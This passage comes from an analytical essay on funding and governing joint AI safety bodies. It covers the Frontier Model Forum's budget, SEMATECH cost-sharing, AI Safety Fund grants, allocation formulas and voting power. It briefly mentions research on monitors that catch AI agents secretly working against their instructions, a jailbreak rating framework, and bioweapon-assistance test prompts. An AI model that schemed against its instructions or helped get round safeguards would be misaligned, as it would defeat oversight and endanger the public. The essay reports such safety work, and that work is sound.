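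AI developers don't know this, and each has a reason to understate how much it values the work. Many different splits can also reach the target, so firms may hold out for a better one until the plan collapses. The threat to cancel may not be believable either. If five of the six identical firms have signed and the last refuses, the five would still gain 0.5 each by going ahead without it. The last firm may expect them to do so and refuse in order to gain 1.5 without paying. A lower target makes this problem worse. If four pledges are enough, every firm would rather be one of the two that don't sign.

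An assurance contract also needs a funding target that people believe in. It suits a dangerous-capability test well, because the test has a known price and half a test is of little use. General safety research has no natural minimum, so whatever target the firms choose, they will be tempted to spend the money they have raised even if they miss it.

American chipmakers made a conditional offer in 1987 when they planned SEMATECH, a consortium for research on semiconductor manufacturing. According to Tech Monitor, the board of their trade association agreed to seek $125 million a year from interested members, provided the US government matched it. The board suggested that each member pay 1% of its sales, hoped for 20 to 30 members, and wanted the government to commit for six years. The chipmakers could probably insist on the condition more easily with the government than with another chipmaker,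 since no one else was likely to supply $125 million in the government's place.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can afford

The Frontier Model Forum reported operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. It does not explain how it sets its members' fees. The totals would fit equal annual dues of $500,000 per firm, with four firms paying in the first year and six in the second. As of September 2026, its news page listed no accounts for fiscal 2026.

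In the Forum's first year, from July 2023 to June 2024, dues came to $2,000,000 and spending to $1,026,420, according to a copy of its tax filing published by the website Civic Intelligence. About $402,000 went on salaries and benefits, $202,000 on legal fees, $165,000 on advertising and $74,000 on travel. The Forum made no grants from this budget. It was still setting itself up, and hired its first employee besides the executive director only in March 2024.

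The Forum finished that year with net assets of $974,676, enough to cover eleven more months at the same rate of spending. But $500,000 of that was money it was still owed, which would match one member's dues. It had about $403,000 in cash and no endowment.

A budget of this size can pay for a small staff, working groups and their reports, but not much research. Grants from the AI Safety Fund averaged about $333,000 in the first round and $473,000 in the second, so the Forum's entire 2025 revenue would have paid for between six and nine of them. If the dues are $500,000 each, they are too small for the choice of formula to matter much to companies like Google and Microsoft, though it would matter more for a body that needed a hundred times as much.

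In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a body that would need far more than the Forum's budget. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. Developers would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. It would need to update its tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually to write its own tests that developers had not seen. Hassabis gave no figure for its funding, but argued that it would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry" so that the body could attract leading technical staff and pay for large-scale computing.

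The body would need a lot of money, and part of the case for raising it from the companies whose models it tests is that the public alternative looks weak. The US government already has a testing organisation, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but people in the industry doubt that it has enough money or expertise to test the most advanced systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

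Industry funding also raises suspicion, especially among firms outside the group. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to letting those companies decide who writes them.

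The FINRA comparison is also less reassuring for the early years of Hassabis's plan. Most brokers cannot avoid FINRA's fees by resigning, but the body he proposes would become compulsory only after its tests had proved reliable. It would have to hire staff and buy computing time while its funders could still withdraw.

### How SEMATECH was paid for

SEMATECH, whose members also competed fiercely, raised far more than the Frontier Model Forum. It started with fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. Each paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*).

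The federal government matched the industry's money with up to $100 million a year, bringing the annual budget to about $200 million. The government initially committed $500 million over five years, according to *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The chipmakers had asked for somewhat more money and an extra year, and had hoped for more members.

Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months at a time. Several executives said the technology spread most easily through this personal contact. Intel, which put in about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production.

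The minimum dues were expensive for small firms. A company with $50 million in sales would have paid 2% of that amount, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

The SEMATECH consortium at first gave its members exclusive benefits. Suppliers that developed equipment with its help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and only members could license its findings for the first two years. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly, and SEMATECH had dropped the ban on equipment sales by the end of 1991. AI developers would have even more reason to avoid restricting safety findings this way, since an accident at a firm denied those findings could hurt members too.

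### When members spend less on their own research

Irwin and Klenow asked whether SEMATECH led its members to do more research or let them do the same research for less money. Members' total spending on research and development (R&D) should have risen if they had committed themselves to work that each would otherwise have left to others, and fallen if they had mainly shared work that each was already doing.

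Irwin and Klenow compared R&D as a share of sales at SEMATECH members and non-members, using data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 firms, six of which had been members. After accounting for each firm's usual spending, its age and changes across the industry, they found that membership was associated with a fall in that share of between 1 and 1.8 percentage points. Taking 1.4 as a rough middle figure, they estimated that members spent $300 million less on R&D in 1991 than they would have without SEMATECH, which reduced R&D across the whole sample by 9%.

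These figures include the members' dues, so a firm that paid 1% of its sales to SEMATECH and still spent 1.4% of sales less on research overall must have cut its own research by 2.4% of sales. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members had mostly been sharing research, which saved them money without reducing what they learned. On their account, firms have enough reason to share without a government subsidy.

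The estimate is less reliable than it looks. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reran the analysis on the original data and found that one published effect, a fall of 1.04 points, came out at only 0.01. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added more chip companies and extended the data to 1998, but their estimates were also imprecise. They thought SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' spending somewhat, but that this could not show whether the subsidy was justified.

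They also pointed out that sharing costs can lead to more research. Suppose two firms must each complete the same preliminary work before starting different projects. If they split the cost of that work, projects that neither could afford before may become worthwhile.

A fall in AI safety spending is clearly a saving when firms would otherwise have built the same test several times. The saving is less clear for research into how models behave, because independent teams may find different problems and one team can catch another's mistakes. No common fund can replace the security around each developer's own models, so a developer that cut its security budget because it had paid its dues would be less safe.

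Safety research also differs from chip research in who benefits. In the economic models that Flamm and Wang review, if much of the benefit of research goes to others, firms that set their budgets together spend more than they would separately, and if little of it does, they spend less. Much of the benefit of safety research goes to others, so a joint budget ought to raise total spending. If spending fell after AI developers formed a common fund, they might have stopped duplicating work, or each might be relying on the others.

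Of the four arrangements in the same models, a joint laboratory produces the largest amount of useful research if its funders agree on their contributions together, and the smallest if each firm gives whatever it likes. A body that relied on voluntary gifts could therefore lead to less useful research than having no body at all.

Chipmakers could also tell more easily than AI developers can whether they had cut research too much, because poor research led to faulty chips and lost sales. A developer that neglects safety research may see no consequences for years, and AI companies generally don't publish their safety spending in a form that outsiders can compare. A voluntary body could ask members to report their own safety spending, apart from their dues, to see whether the common fund was adding to that spending or replacing it.

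### When a large payer threatens to leave

In the example with a budget of 60, the largest firm provides half the money under proportional dues, a quarter with the cap and a sixth under equal dues. If it left under proportional dues, the others would have to double their payments to 20, 13, 13, 8 and 6 to restore the budget. Assuming the work is worth a fifth of revenue to each firm, those payments would equal its full value to them. The largest firm may therefore get its way just by hinting that it might leave. At SEMATECH, larger firms reputedly had more say over what the consortium studied.

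Members can also leave over how their money is spent. SEMATECH moved from developing manufacturing processes itself to giving grants to equipment makers. The amount going to equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, out of a budget of $233 million. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their departure in January 1992 and Harris a year later, all three unhappy with the change. Companies may also stay out for reasons that have little to do with the body itself. Samsung and LG did not join SEMATECH's international successor in the late 1990s because they were short of money, according to Semiconductor Digest, which estimated the average cost by dividing a budget of about $80 million among 15 members, or roughly $5 million each.

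The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be more exposed to a company withdrawing, at least at first. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shared its costs equally, each would provide a third. In September 2026, the three had not settled the terms of membership and did not expect the authority to assess Meta initially, according to Li Jia's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Mark Zuckerberg opposes joint safety standards, so Meta is unlikely to make up the difference if one of the three withdraws.

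A notice period gives a body time to adjust when a member leaves. SEMATECH's members had to give two years' notice. In the example, that would bring in another 60 from the largest firm under proportional dues. Multi-year pledges also give the body time, and firms can write them as contracts that a court will enforce, even though the body itself has no legal authority. But a firm unsure of the body's value may prefer to pay a year at a time.

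An endowment would let the body fund itself from investment returns. At a yearly payout of 4%, the Frontier Model Forum would need $75 million to replace its 2025 revenue, while a body with SEMATECH's annual budget of $200 million would need $5 billion. Members would have to contribute 25 years' dues at once and would lose most of their influence over how the body spent them. Losing that influence would make it harder for a member to push for easier tests, but it would also leave members with little they could do if the work were poor.

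SEMATECH survived the loss of its largest funder when its federal subsidy ended in 1996. Flamm and Wang report that its members then paid more than they had before. By then they had had eight years to judge whether the research was useful to them. A new AI safety body would have to ask for its largest sums before it had a record for members to judge.

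## How pooled safety money is allocated

The AI Safety Fund (AISF) is the main example so far of competing frontier developers jointly funding outside research. It began in October 2023 with commitments of more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, and the Forum now puts the total at $12 million. The donors were the Forum's four founding firms and four philanthropic donors, but the Forum's announcements do not give each one's share. In the summer of 2023, the four firms had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report flaws in their models, and the Forum considered the fund an important part of keeping that promise.

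### Two rounds of grants

The Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy that worked on subjects from climate to public health, managed the fund at first. In a first round announced in April 2024, it gave $4 million to 12 recipients without an open competition. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes the recipients as "solicited grantees" who would develop new ways to evaluate frontier models.

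The second round was open to all eligible applicants. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity research offered between $350,000 and $600,000 for projects of up to a year. Another *RFP* (2024) from the fund, on AI agents and synthetic media, set a limit of $500,000. Both calls listed the same eight criteria, including practical impact, feasibility, the team's record and the handling of dangerous findings.

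The Meridian Institute (2025), which managed the fund, announced on 12 May that it faced a financial crisis and would close by the end of September. The Frontier Model Forum, which dates the announcement to June, took over the fund. Applicants had submitted proposals by the end of January 2025, but the Forum did not award the grants until November. It chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals and gave them just over $5.2 million in total.

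The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named the recipients in December. For example, Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their instructions, and Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity with and without AI tools. A one-year project that started in November 2025 would finish almost two years after its researchers designed it, and developers would have released several generations of models in that time.

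If the fund did have $12 million, at most about $2.8 million remains, before subtracting administrative costs. That would pay for up to six more grants the size of those in the second round. The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend it on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", but its *AI Safety Fund* page listed no third round in August 2026.

### What the grants produced

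The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test. Many of its 322 questions include original photographs or microscope images, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Developers were still using the test in November 2026, when the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave a new model's results on the questions that need no images. That report puts the full test at 279 questions, so the two counts may be for different versions.

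Nemesys Insights, another grantee, wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether a model would help someone make a bacterial weapon. In June 2025 the Forum was holding back the prompts and the related papers until reviewers had judged whether publication would help attackers. The first paper has since been published, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites it.

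Outside the fund, the Forum has also financed a trial with the non-profit Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting biology tasks in a laboratory, half with access to AI models and the internet and half with access to only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that the AI users were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks, although they needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cells. So few people in either group finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and developers have released much stronger models since.

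The trial also suggests that a high score on the virology test may overstate how much a model helps a beginner. Experts wrote the test's questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to spot a wrong answer. Funding only question sets, which are cheaper and quicker than laboratory trials, would not have revealed this problem.

### Who chose the grants

When Meridian, a separate organisation, ran the fund, the calls for proposals described the fund as "independent of its funders" and promised that criticism of those funders would not rule out a proposal. But the developers had some influence from the start. The launch announcement promised Meridian an advisory committee that would include unnamed "experts from AI companies", and the Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) said that it would draw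 on the expertise of the Forum's members.

That separation ended in 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum, by its own account, awarded the second-round grants. The Forum answers to a board with one representative from each of its six member firms, several of whom lead their company's policy or public affairs work. Amazon and Meta therefore gained a role in overseeing the fund's manager, though neither is a named donor. The philanthropic donors have no seat on the board.

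An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page said that Meridian administered the fund "independently". The current page says that the Forum manages it directly. The fund's notice of the transfer, which survives in an unofficial copy, presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. That connection may well help, since developers know which tests they lack. The transfer also means that the firms whose models the grantees study now oversee the organisation that pays the grantees.

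It is hard to tell how much this affected the second round. Meridian had written the criteria and collected the proposals before it closed. The Forum refers to a "rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers. The Forum also does not say in its announcements whether Meridian's evaluators had finished scoring before the transfer, whether company staff took part, or how much each project received. The calls for proposals did link to a conflict-of-interest policy and a template grant agreement.

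Other funds disclose more. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported, under their own names, that the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-financed fund that makes many AI safety grants, accepted 159 of 825 applications over eleven months. They also gave the total paid to the 25 grantees who had asked to be anonymous in the report. The UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs a pooled fund for alignment research and has published its size, £27 million, and OpenAI's share, £5.6 million. The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The Forum could easily publish similar figures.

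### Panels, earmarks and equal shares

Usually, a panel of experts scores each proposal and the fund pays for the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. This makes good use of specialist knowledge, but averaging the scores favours proposals that nobody dislikes. A proposal that all five reviewers score 7 out of 10 beats one with scores of 10, 10, 10, 2 and 1, which averages 6.6. The panel's independence also depends on the independence of the people who appoint it.

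Contributors can instead earmark their money for particular work, as the backers of the laboratory trial did. A firm may give more if it can choose the project, but the group can then leave work that everyone values unfunded. For example, if six firms each earmark all their money for their own first choice, a shared virology test that all six rank second gets nothing.

Earmarks can also have no effect. Suppose a fund plans to spend 20 on biology and 20 on cybersecurity, and one firm then insists that its 10 go to biology. The managers can count that 10 towards the 20 they had already planned, leaving both amounts unchanged. An earmark changes the allocation only if it is larger than what the fund would have spent on the subject anyway.

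Dividing the money equally leaves little to argue over once the recipients are known, but it ignores differences in cost. If $1 million is split equally between a question set that needs $200,000 and a laboratory trial that needs $800,000, the question set gets $300,000 too much and the trial $300,000 too little, although the total would cover both. Equal shares also reward a research group that splits one proposal into two.

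### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, one of the AISF's donors, uses a method called the S-process. Recommenders estimate how much good each additional sum given to a project would do. For example, a recommender might judge a project's first $100,000 essential and its third $100,000 nearly useless. An algorithm then allocates the money in small steps, each going where one recommender thinks it would do the most good.

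In a simplified example, Ana and Ben share $600,000 among three projects. They give these values to the first, second and third $100,000 for each project:

| Project | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Virology test | 10, 6, 1 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Agent monitoring | 7, 5, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Attacks on the donors' safeguards | 2, 1, 0 | 9, 8, 2 |

They take turns, and the algorithm takes account of what each project has already received:

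1. Ana's first $100,000 goes to the virology test, which she values at 10.
2. Ben's goes to the attacks on safeguards, at 9.
3. Ana's next goes to agent monitoring, at 7, because a second sum for the virology test is worth only 6 to her.
4. Ben's goes to the attacks on safeguards again, at 8.
5. Ana's last goes to the virology test, at 6.
6. Ben's last also goes to the virology test, because he values its third $100,000 at 4 and everything else at no more than 2.

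The virology test receives $300,000, the attacks on safeguards $200,000 and agent monitoring $100,000. Ana saw almost no value in attacking the donors' safeguards, but Ben's enthusiasm was enough to get the work funded. This helps if some recommenders would rather avoid research that could embarrass the donors. But a single recommender can also get a bad idea funded, so the real process includes discussions in which recommenders can persuade one another to change the values they assigned.

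In the full version, donors state how much they value giving each recommender more money to allocate, so a donor who disliked Ben's choices could give him less. Six competing developers would have to agree on the recommenders and how much to trust each of them, which could be as hard as agreeing on the grants.

### Quadratic funding

*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposes a formula that allocates money without a panel. Contributors give directly to the projects they value, and a sponsor adds a subsidy that is larger when more of them support the same project. A project's total funding equals the sum of the square roots of its individual contributions, squared.

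If one firm gives 6, the project receives 6, because the square root of 6, squared, is 6. If six firms give 1 each, the square roots of their contributions add up to 6, and squaring that sum gives the project 36. The firms pay 6 in total in both cases, but in the second the sponsor adds 30.

| Contributions | Firms pay | Project receives | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm gives 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
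| Two firms give 3 each | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Three firms give 2 each | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Six firms give 1 each | 6 | 36 | 30 |

The formula corrects firms' incentive to underpay. When six firms give equal amounts, a small extra contribution from one firm raises the project's funding by six times that amount. In the earlier example, where a unit of research is worth 0.3 to each firm, a firm that pays for one more unit therefore gains about 1.8 for itself, which is what one unsubsidised unit is worth to all six firms combined.

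This also works when firms contribute unequal amounts. Let c be one firm's contribution and S the sum of the square roots of all contributions. A small increase in the firm's contribution raises the project's funding by S/√c times as much, so the firm stops adding money when another unit of project funding is worth √c/S to it. Across all firms, these values sum to 1. Giving therefore stops when another unit of funding, which costs 1, is worth 1 to the group, and that is the best point to stop.

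The result assumes that someone else pays the subsidy. If the six firms split it equally, a firm that added one unit would pay that unit plus a sixth of the 5 units of subsidy it triggered, or 1.83 in all, to gain 1.8, so it would do better not to give. The subsidy would have to come from philanthropists, a government or dues that the firms had already paid and could not get back.

*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) also examines the problem of sponsors' limited budgets. Suppose six firms give 1 each to one project and two firms give 3 each to another. Under the formula, the subsidies would be 30 and 6. If the sponsor has only 12, it can pay a third of each, so the projects receive 16 and 8 in total. The more popular project still gets more, but each contribution attracts less extra money, so firms have less reason to give.

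Collusion is a more serious weakness. Suppose each of the six firms has a project useful only to itself. If each gives 6 to its own project, the sponsor adds nothing. But if they all agree to give 1 to every project, each firm still spends 6 and each project receives 36. The sponsor then pays 180 in subsidies for projects that each benefit only one firm. A single firm could get a similar subsidy by giving five rivals 1 each to pass on to its project.

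Deals to trade favours are hard to organise among thousands of strangers, but six developers whose staff already meet in working groups could arrange one quickly. Checking identities would stop a firm from posing as several contributors, but real firms could still trade favours.

Vitalik Buterin and colleagues suggested that variants of the formula could limit its cost and help protect against collusion. Buterin later proposed a smaller subsidy for pairs of contributors who often back the same projects. But AI developers face many of the same dangers and have good reasons to support the same work, so the smaller subsidy would also penalise honest agreement. With so few contributors, a panel or the S-process would probably be safer.

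### When evaluators and computers run short

Many firms can use the same published test, but a week an evaluator spends on one firm's model cannot go to another's. A testing body therefore has to ration its evaluators' time and its computers, as well as its money. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists jointly developing and running standard evaluations among the ways developers could cooperate.

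Suppose such a body has ten evaluators, and a full test keeps them all busy for ten working days. If three developers submit models on the same day and the models are tested one at a time, the results arrive after two, four and six weeks. If the developers submitted their models 30 days before release, the limit in Hassabis's proposal, the last one would have to release its model without the result or wait another 12 days while its rivals sold theirs. Developers would learn to book early and submit unfinished models to keep their place, which would make the tests less informative about the models customers get.

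Quotas avoid the rush. In a quarter with 60 working days, the ten evaluators could run six full tests, one for each of six developers. But a developer with two new models would have to leave one untested, while a developer with none would waste its turn. Letting developers sell their turns would help, but a developer might refuse to sell to a close rival, or buy up turns to slow that rival down. Returning unused turns to the body would be safer.

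The body could also prioritize the most dangerous models. It might spend one working day screening each of the six, then spend 27 of the remaining 54 days on each of the two that looked most worrying. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* takes a similar approach to flaws in safeguards. It rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, and how easy it is to use and to discover, so that security teams can deal with the worst first.

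Models are harder to rank than jailbreaks, because nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone tests it, and much of the early information comes from its developer. Developers would exaggerate the risk if a high rating brought quicker results, and play it down if it brought a longer delay. Evaluators also have to agree with one another, and the Forum plans to check whether they give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

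More computers can shorten some tests, but cells still take days to grow. Two new models came out during the eight-week laboratory trial, so the researchers had to add them partway through. Such trials make more sense for questions that several developers share, such as how much novices gain from AI, than for checking each release.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share resources that one user can exhaust for the rest, such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation water. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight features of the arrangements that had lasted:

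- It is clear who may use the resource and what it includes.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what users take is in proportion to what they put in.
- Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
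- Governments let the users make their own rules.
- Large systems have several layers of organisation, each with its own tasks.

Elinor Ostrom studied the irrigation system around Valencia, Spain, where farmers along a canal take water in turn. A farmer who is waiting has good reason to notice if the one ahead takes too long, so the system needs little outside policing. A testing body could get the same effect by showing all its members how many hours its evaluators had spent on each developer's models.

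Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of such arrangements in 2010 and found good support for Ostrom's features. Most of the cases concerned natural resources that people needed for a living. A developer excluded from a voluntary testing body can still release its model, whereas a farmer cut off from water loses the crop. Exclusion would therefore be a weak penalty for developers unless customers, insurers or governments cared about the test results.

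### Paying for research that may embarrass the payers

Through the AISF, AI developers paid for research that could show their own models to be unsafe. They can influence such research without suppressing results, by steering money towards harmless questions, preferring researchers they find easy to work with, or delaying publication. Researchers may also soften their conclusions without being asked, especially if they hope for another grant and have few other funders.

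Medicine has the best evidence on how funders influence research. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap. Sponsors can influence results by choosing what to compare, so a fund needs to protect both the choice of questions and the conduct of the research from its funders' influence.

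The AISF paid only for research on models that developers had already deployed. This was practical, since outsiders can rarely get access to unreleased models, but it excluded research on what happens inside a company before release, where an outside study could embarrass a developer most. Judging by their titles, the winning projects deal with technical questions, and none examines whether a developer kept its safety promises. The Forum has not published the rejected proposals, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone proposed such a study.

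Some grantees also depend on the industry in more than one way. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights had both used the fund's money to produce tests before they won second-round grants. Nemesys had also evaluated a model for Amazon, a member of the Forum. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that the model directly answered 44 prompts that experts had said it should definitely not answer. Nemesys concluded that the model had a capability necessary but not sufficient for crossing Amazon's own danger threshold for biological weapons. An evaluator with ties to the industry can therefore report unwelcome findings, though Nemesys did not say that the model had crossed the threshold.

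The researchers in the laboratory trial registered their main question before they started and finalised their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI, so neither they nor the funders could switch to a more convenient measure after seeing the results. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. A ten-person advisory board decided whether to allow publication, because some findings might have helped attackers. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one seat on the board.

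Reviewing biology results for dangerous content is reasonable, but reviewers could use the same power to hide an embarrassing result. The funders held two of the ten seats, which did not give them control. A stricter rule would let funders warn the board about a danger but not vote on publication, and would require the board, by a set date, to publish the results or explain why it was withholding them.

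The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution in the United States, has received about half of its core budget from the federal government and about half from the motor industry since 1980. One committee chooses the research and another reviews the results, which the institute publishes whether or not its funders like them. In 2000, its reanalysis of two large studies confirmed the link between fine-particle pollution and early death, a finding that went against the interests of the motor industry, whose engines produce such particles.

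The AISF once had some of this protection, with philanthropists among its donors and a separate manager, Meridian. It lost its manager because Meridian ran short of money, and no one has suggested that the developers forced Meridian out. Founders of a future fund could guard against a similar loss by naming an independent successor in advance and setting aside enough money to pay it.

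## Who gets a seat and how votes are counted

A firm that pays into a voluntary body will want a say in its decisions, and how much it gets depends on how the body admits members and counts their votes. Firms outside the body will want to know these rules too, because they determine who writes the standards that customers or governments may later expect those firms to meet.

### Joining the Frontier Model Forum

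The Frontier Model Forum has three criteria for members: the capability and safety record that Amazon and Meta had to show when they joined, and a clear intention to contribute to the Forum's work. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum gave more detail on its membership page. A member had to:

- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them;
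- show that it reviewed the safety of its models throughout their life, and that a review could delay or suspend a release;
- support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders;
- take part in the Forum's activities and help to fund its safety work for at least three years.

A developer can meet the capability requirement without having the most capable model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model released in December 2026 would have to beat only models already in wide use by December 2025. The Forum chose a broad definition so that more firms could contribute.

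The safety criteria mostly concern documents and procedures. They do not specify how good a firm's safety record must be, so admission depends heavily on who judges the application. If existing members judge it, they are deciding whether to admit a competitor.

The six members' representatives on the board include Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and OpenAI's head of national security policy. No one on the board represents the public, companies that buy AI, researchers who test it, or smaller developers such as Cohere.

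The Forum names its directors but has not published its voting rules. Its website and annual report do not explain:

- how many votes each member has, and whether this depends on dues;
- how many votes a proposal needs, and whether some subjects need more;
- what happens if the board splits three to three;
- who decides on applications, and whether one member can block them;
- whether the members can expel one of their number, and by what vote.

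These gaps matter little while the Forum mainly publishes advice, but they would matter more if it began to set rules, or if xAI applied to join and one of its rivals could veto the application.

### How many votes a proposal should need

If a body of six firms requires unanimity, any member can block a proposal. This protects a firm from a rule aimed at it, but it also lets one firm stop the other five or demand a concession in return for its consent. Under a simple majority, four firms can decide for everyone. A supermajority rule sets a higher threshold, such as two thirds or three quarters. With six members, a two-thirds rule still requires four votes, the same as a simple majority, while a three-quarters rule requires five.

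The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) by the two burdens they place on a member. The member may lose a vote and have to live with a decision that harms it, and it has to spend time and make concessions to reach agreement. Requiring more votes makes a harmful decision less likely but increases the time and concessions needed. The best rule is the one with the lowest total burden.

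Suppose that a proposal always passes with exactly the votes it needs, and that each of six firms is equally likely to be on the losing side. A firm is then outvoted one time in three if four votes are needed, one time in six if five are needed, and never under unanimity. Suppose also that reaching agreement costs each firm 2 with four votes, 4 with five and 9 with all six, because the last firm to agree can demand the most. The table gives each firm's expected total cost for decisions that would harm an outvoted firm by different amounts.

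| Votes needed | Harm of 6 | Harm of 24 | Harm of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 4 | 10 | 22 |
| 5 of 6 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| 6 of 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A simple majority is best for the least harmful decision, which might be the wording of a scale for rating jailbreaks. Five votes are best for the middle one, perhaps a duty to report incidents to rivals. Unanimity is best for the most harmful, such as a delay to a firm's next model. So Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority and expected a group to use different rules for different decisions.

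In a voluntary body, a member that loses a vote can resign, so the defeat never hurts it more than leaving would. If the harm from leaving were only 6 for each firm, the first column would apply to every decision and a simple majority would always look best. But a member might then resign after any serious defeat, and the body would lose its dues and cooperation. A body that wants to keep its members therefore has reason to seek wider agreement than this calculation suggests.

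The calculation also leaves out everyone without a vote. Under a unanimity rule, one developer could block a safeguard that would cost it a few million dollars and protect millions of people.

Members can vote in separate groups. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers, and a motion needs a majority in each. Timber companies therefore cannot outvote environmental groups by signing up more members. An AI body could do the same with developers, the companies that use their models, and independent experts, although any one of the three could then block a decision.

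### Why votes are not the same as power

A body can also give larger members more votes, usually in line with what they pay. But a member's share of the votes can differ greatly from its influence over the result.

Suppose firms A, B, C and D have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 6 of the 10 to pass. Seven combinations of firms can pass it. A firm is critical to a combination if the proposal would fail without that firm's votes.

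| Firms in favour | Votes | Critical firms |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | A, B |
| A, C | 6 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 9 | A |
| A, B, D | 8 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 7 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 6 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 10 | None |

A is critical five times, B and C three times each, and D once, twelve in total. Their shares of power are therefore 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. B has one more vote than C but no more power, because the extra vote makes no difference in any combination. This measure is called the Banzhaf index, after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in 1965 to criticise a county board in New York State. The board's six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes and needed 16 to pass a measure. Any two of the three largest members could pass anything, and the other three could never affect a result.

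A firm's power depends as much on the quota as on its votes. If the quota were 7 votes instead of 6, A would have a veto, because B, C and D could no longer pass anything without it. C's share of power would fall from a quarter to a tenth, even though no firm's votes had changed.

Voting in proportion to dues can give the largest firm far more power than its share of the votes. In the earlier example with a budget of 60, proportional dues were 30, 10, 6.5, 6.5, 4 and 3. If each unit paid bought one vote and a proposal needed more than half, the largest firm could block any proposal and would need only one partner to pass one. It would have half the votes but 31/36 of the power, or 86%. The other five would have 1/36 each, so the firm that paid 10 would have no more influence than the firm that paid 3. With dues capped at 15, the largest firm's share of power would fall to 26%. A cap on dues,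 or a separate cap on votes, therefore spreads control far more than the payments alone suggest.

The Banzhaf index treats every combination of firms as equally likely, but this is doubtful because real firms form alliances. Some members of the Frontier Model Forum own parts of others. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that Microsoft holds roughly 27% of OpenAI and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. Google has also invested in Anthropic.

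Equal votes do not guarantee equal influence. If the Forum gave each member one vote, required four votes to pass a decision, and investors always voted with the companies they had invested in, Amazon, Google and Anthropic would have three votes together, Microsoft and OpenAI two, and Meta one. Nothing could pass without the group of three, which would have three fifths of the power. Meta would have a fifth, as much as Microsoft and OpenAI combined. There is no evidence that the firms vote this way, and several of them compete fiercely despite the investments.

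### Consensus and a packed meeting

Formal standards organisations usually try to reach consensus, which for them means general agreement rather than unanimity. US government policy, set out in a document called Circular A-119, describes what a body that works by consensus should have:

- openness, so that anyone with an interest can take part;
- a balance of interests, so that no single group dominates;
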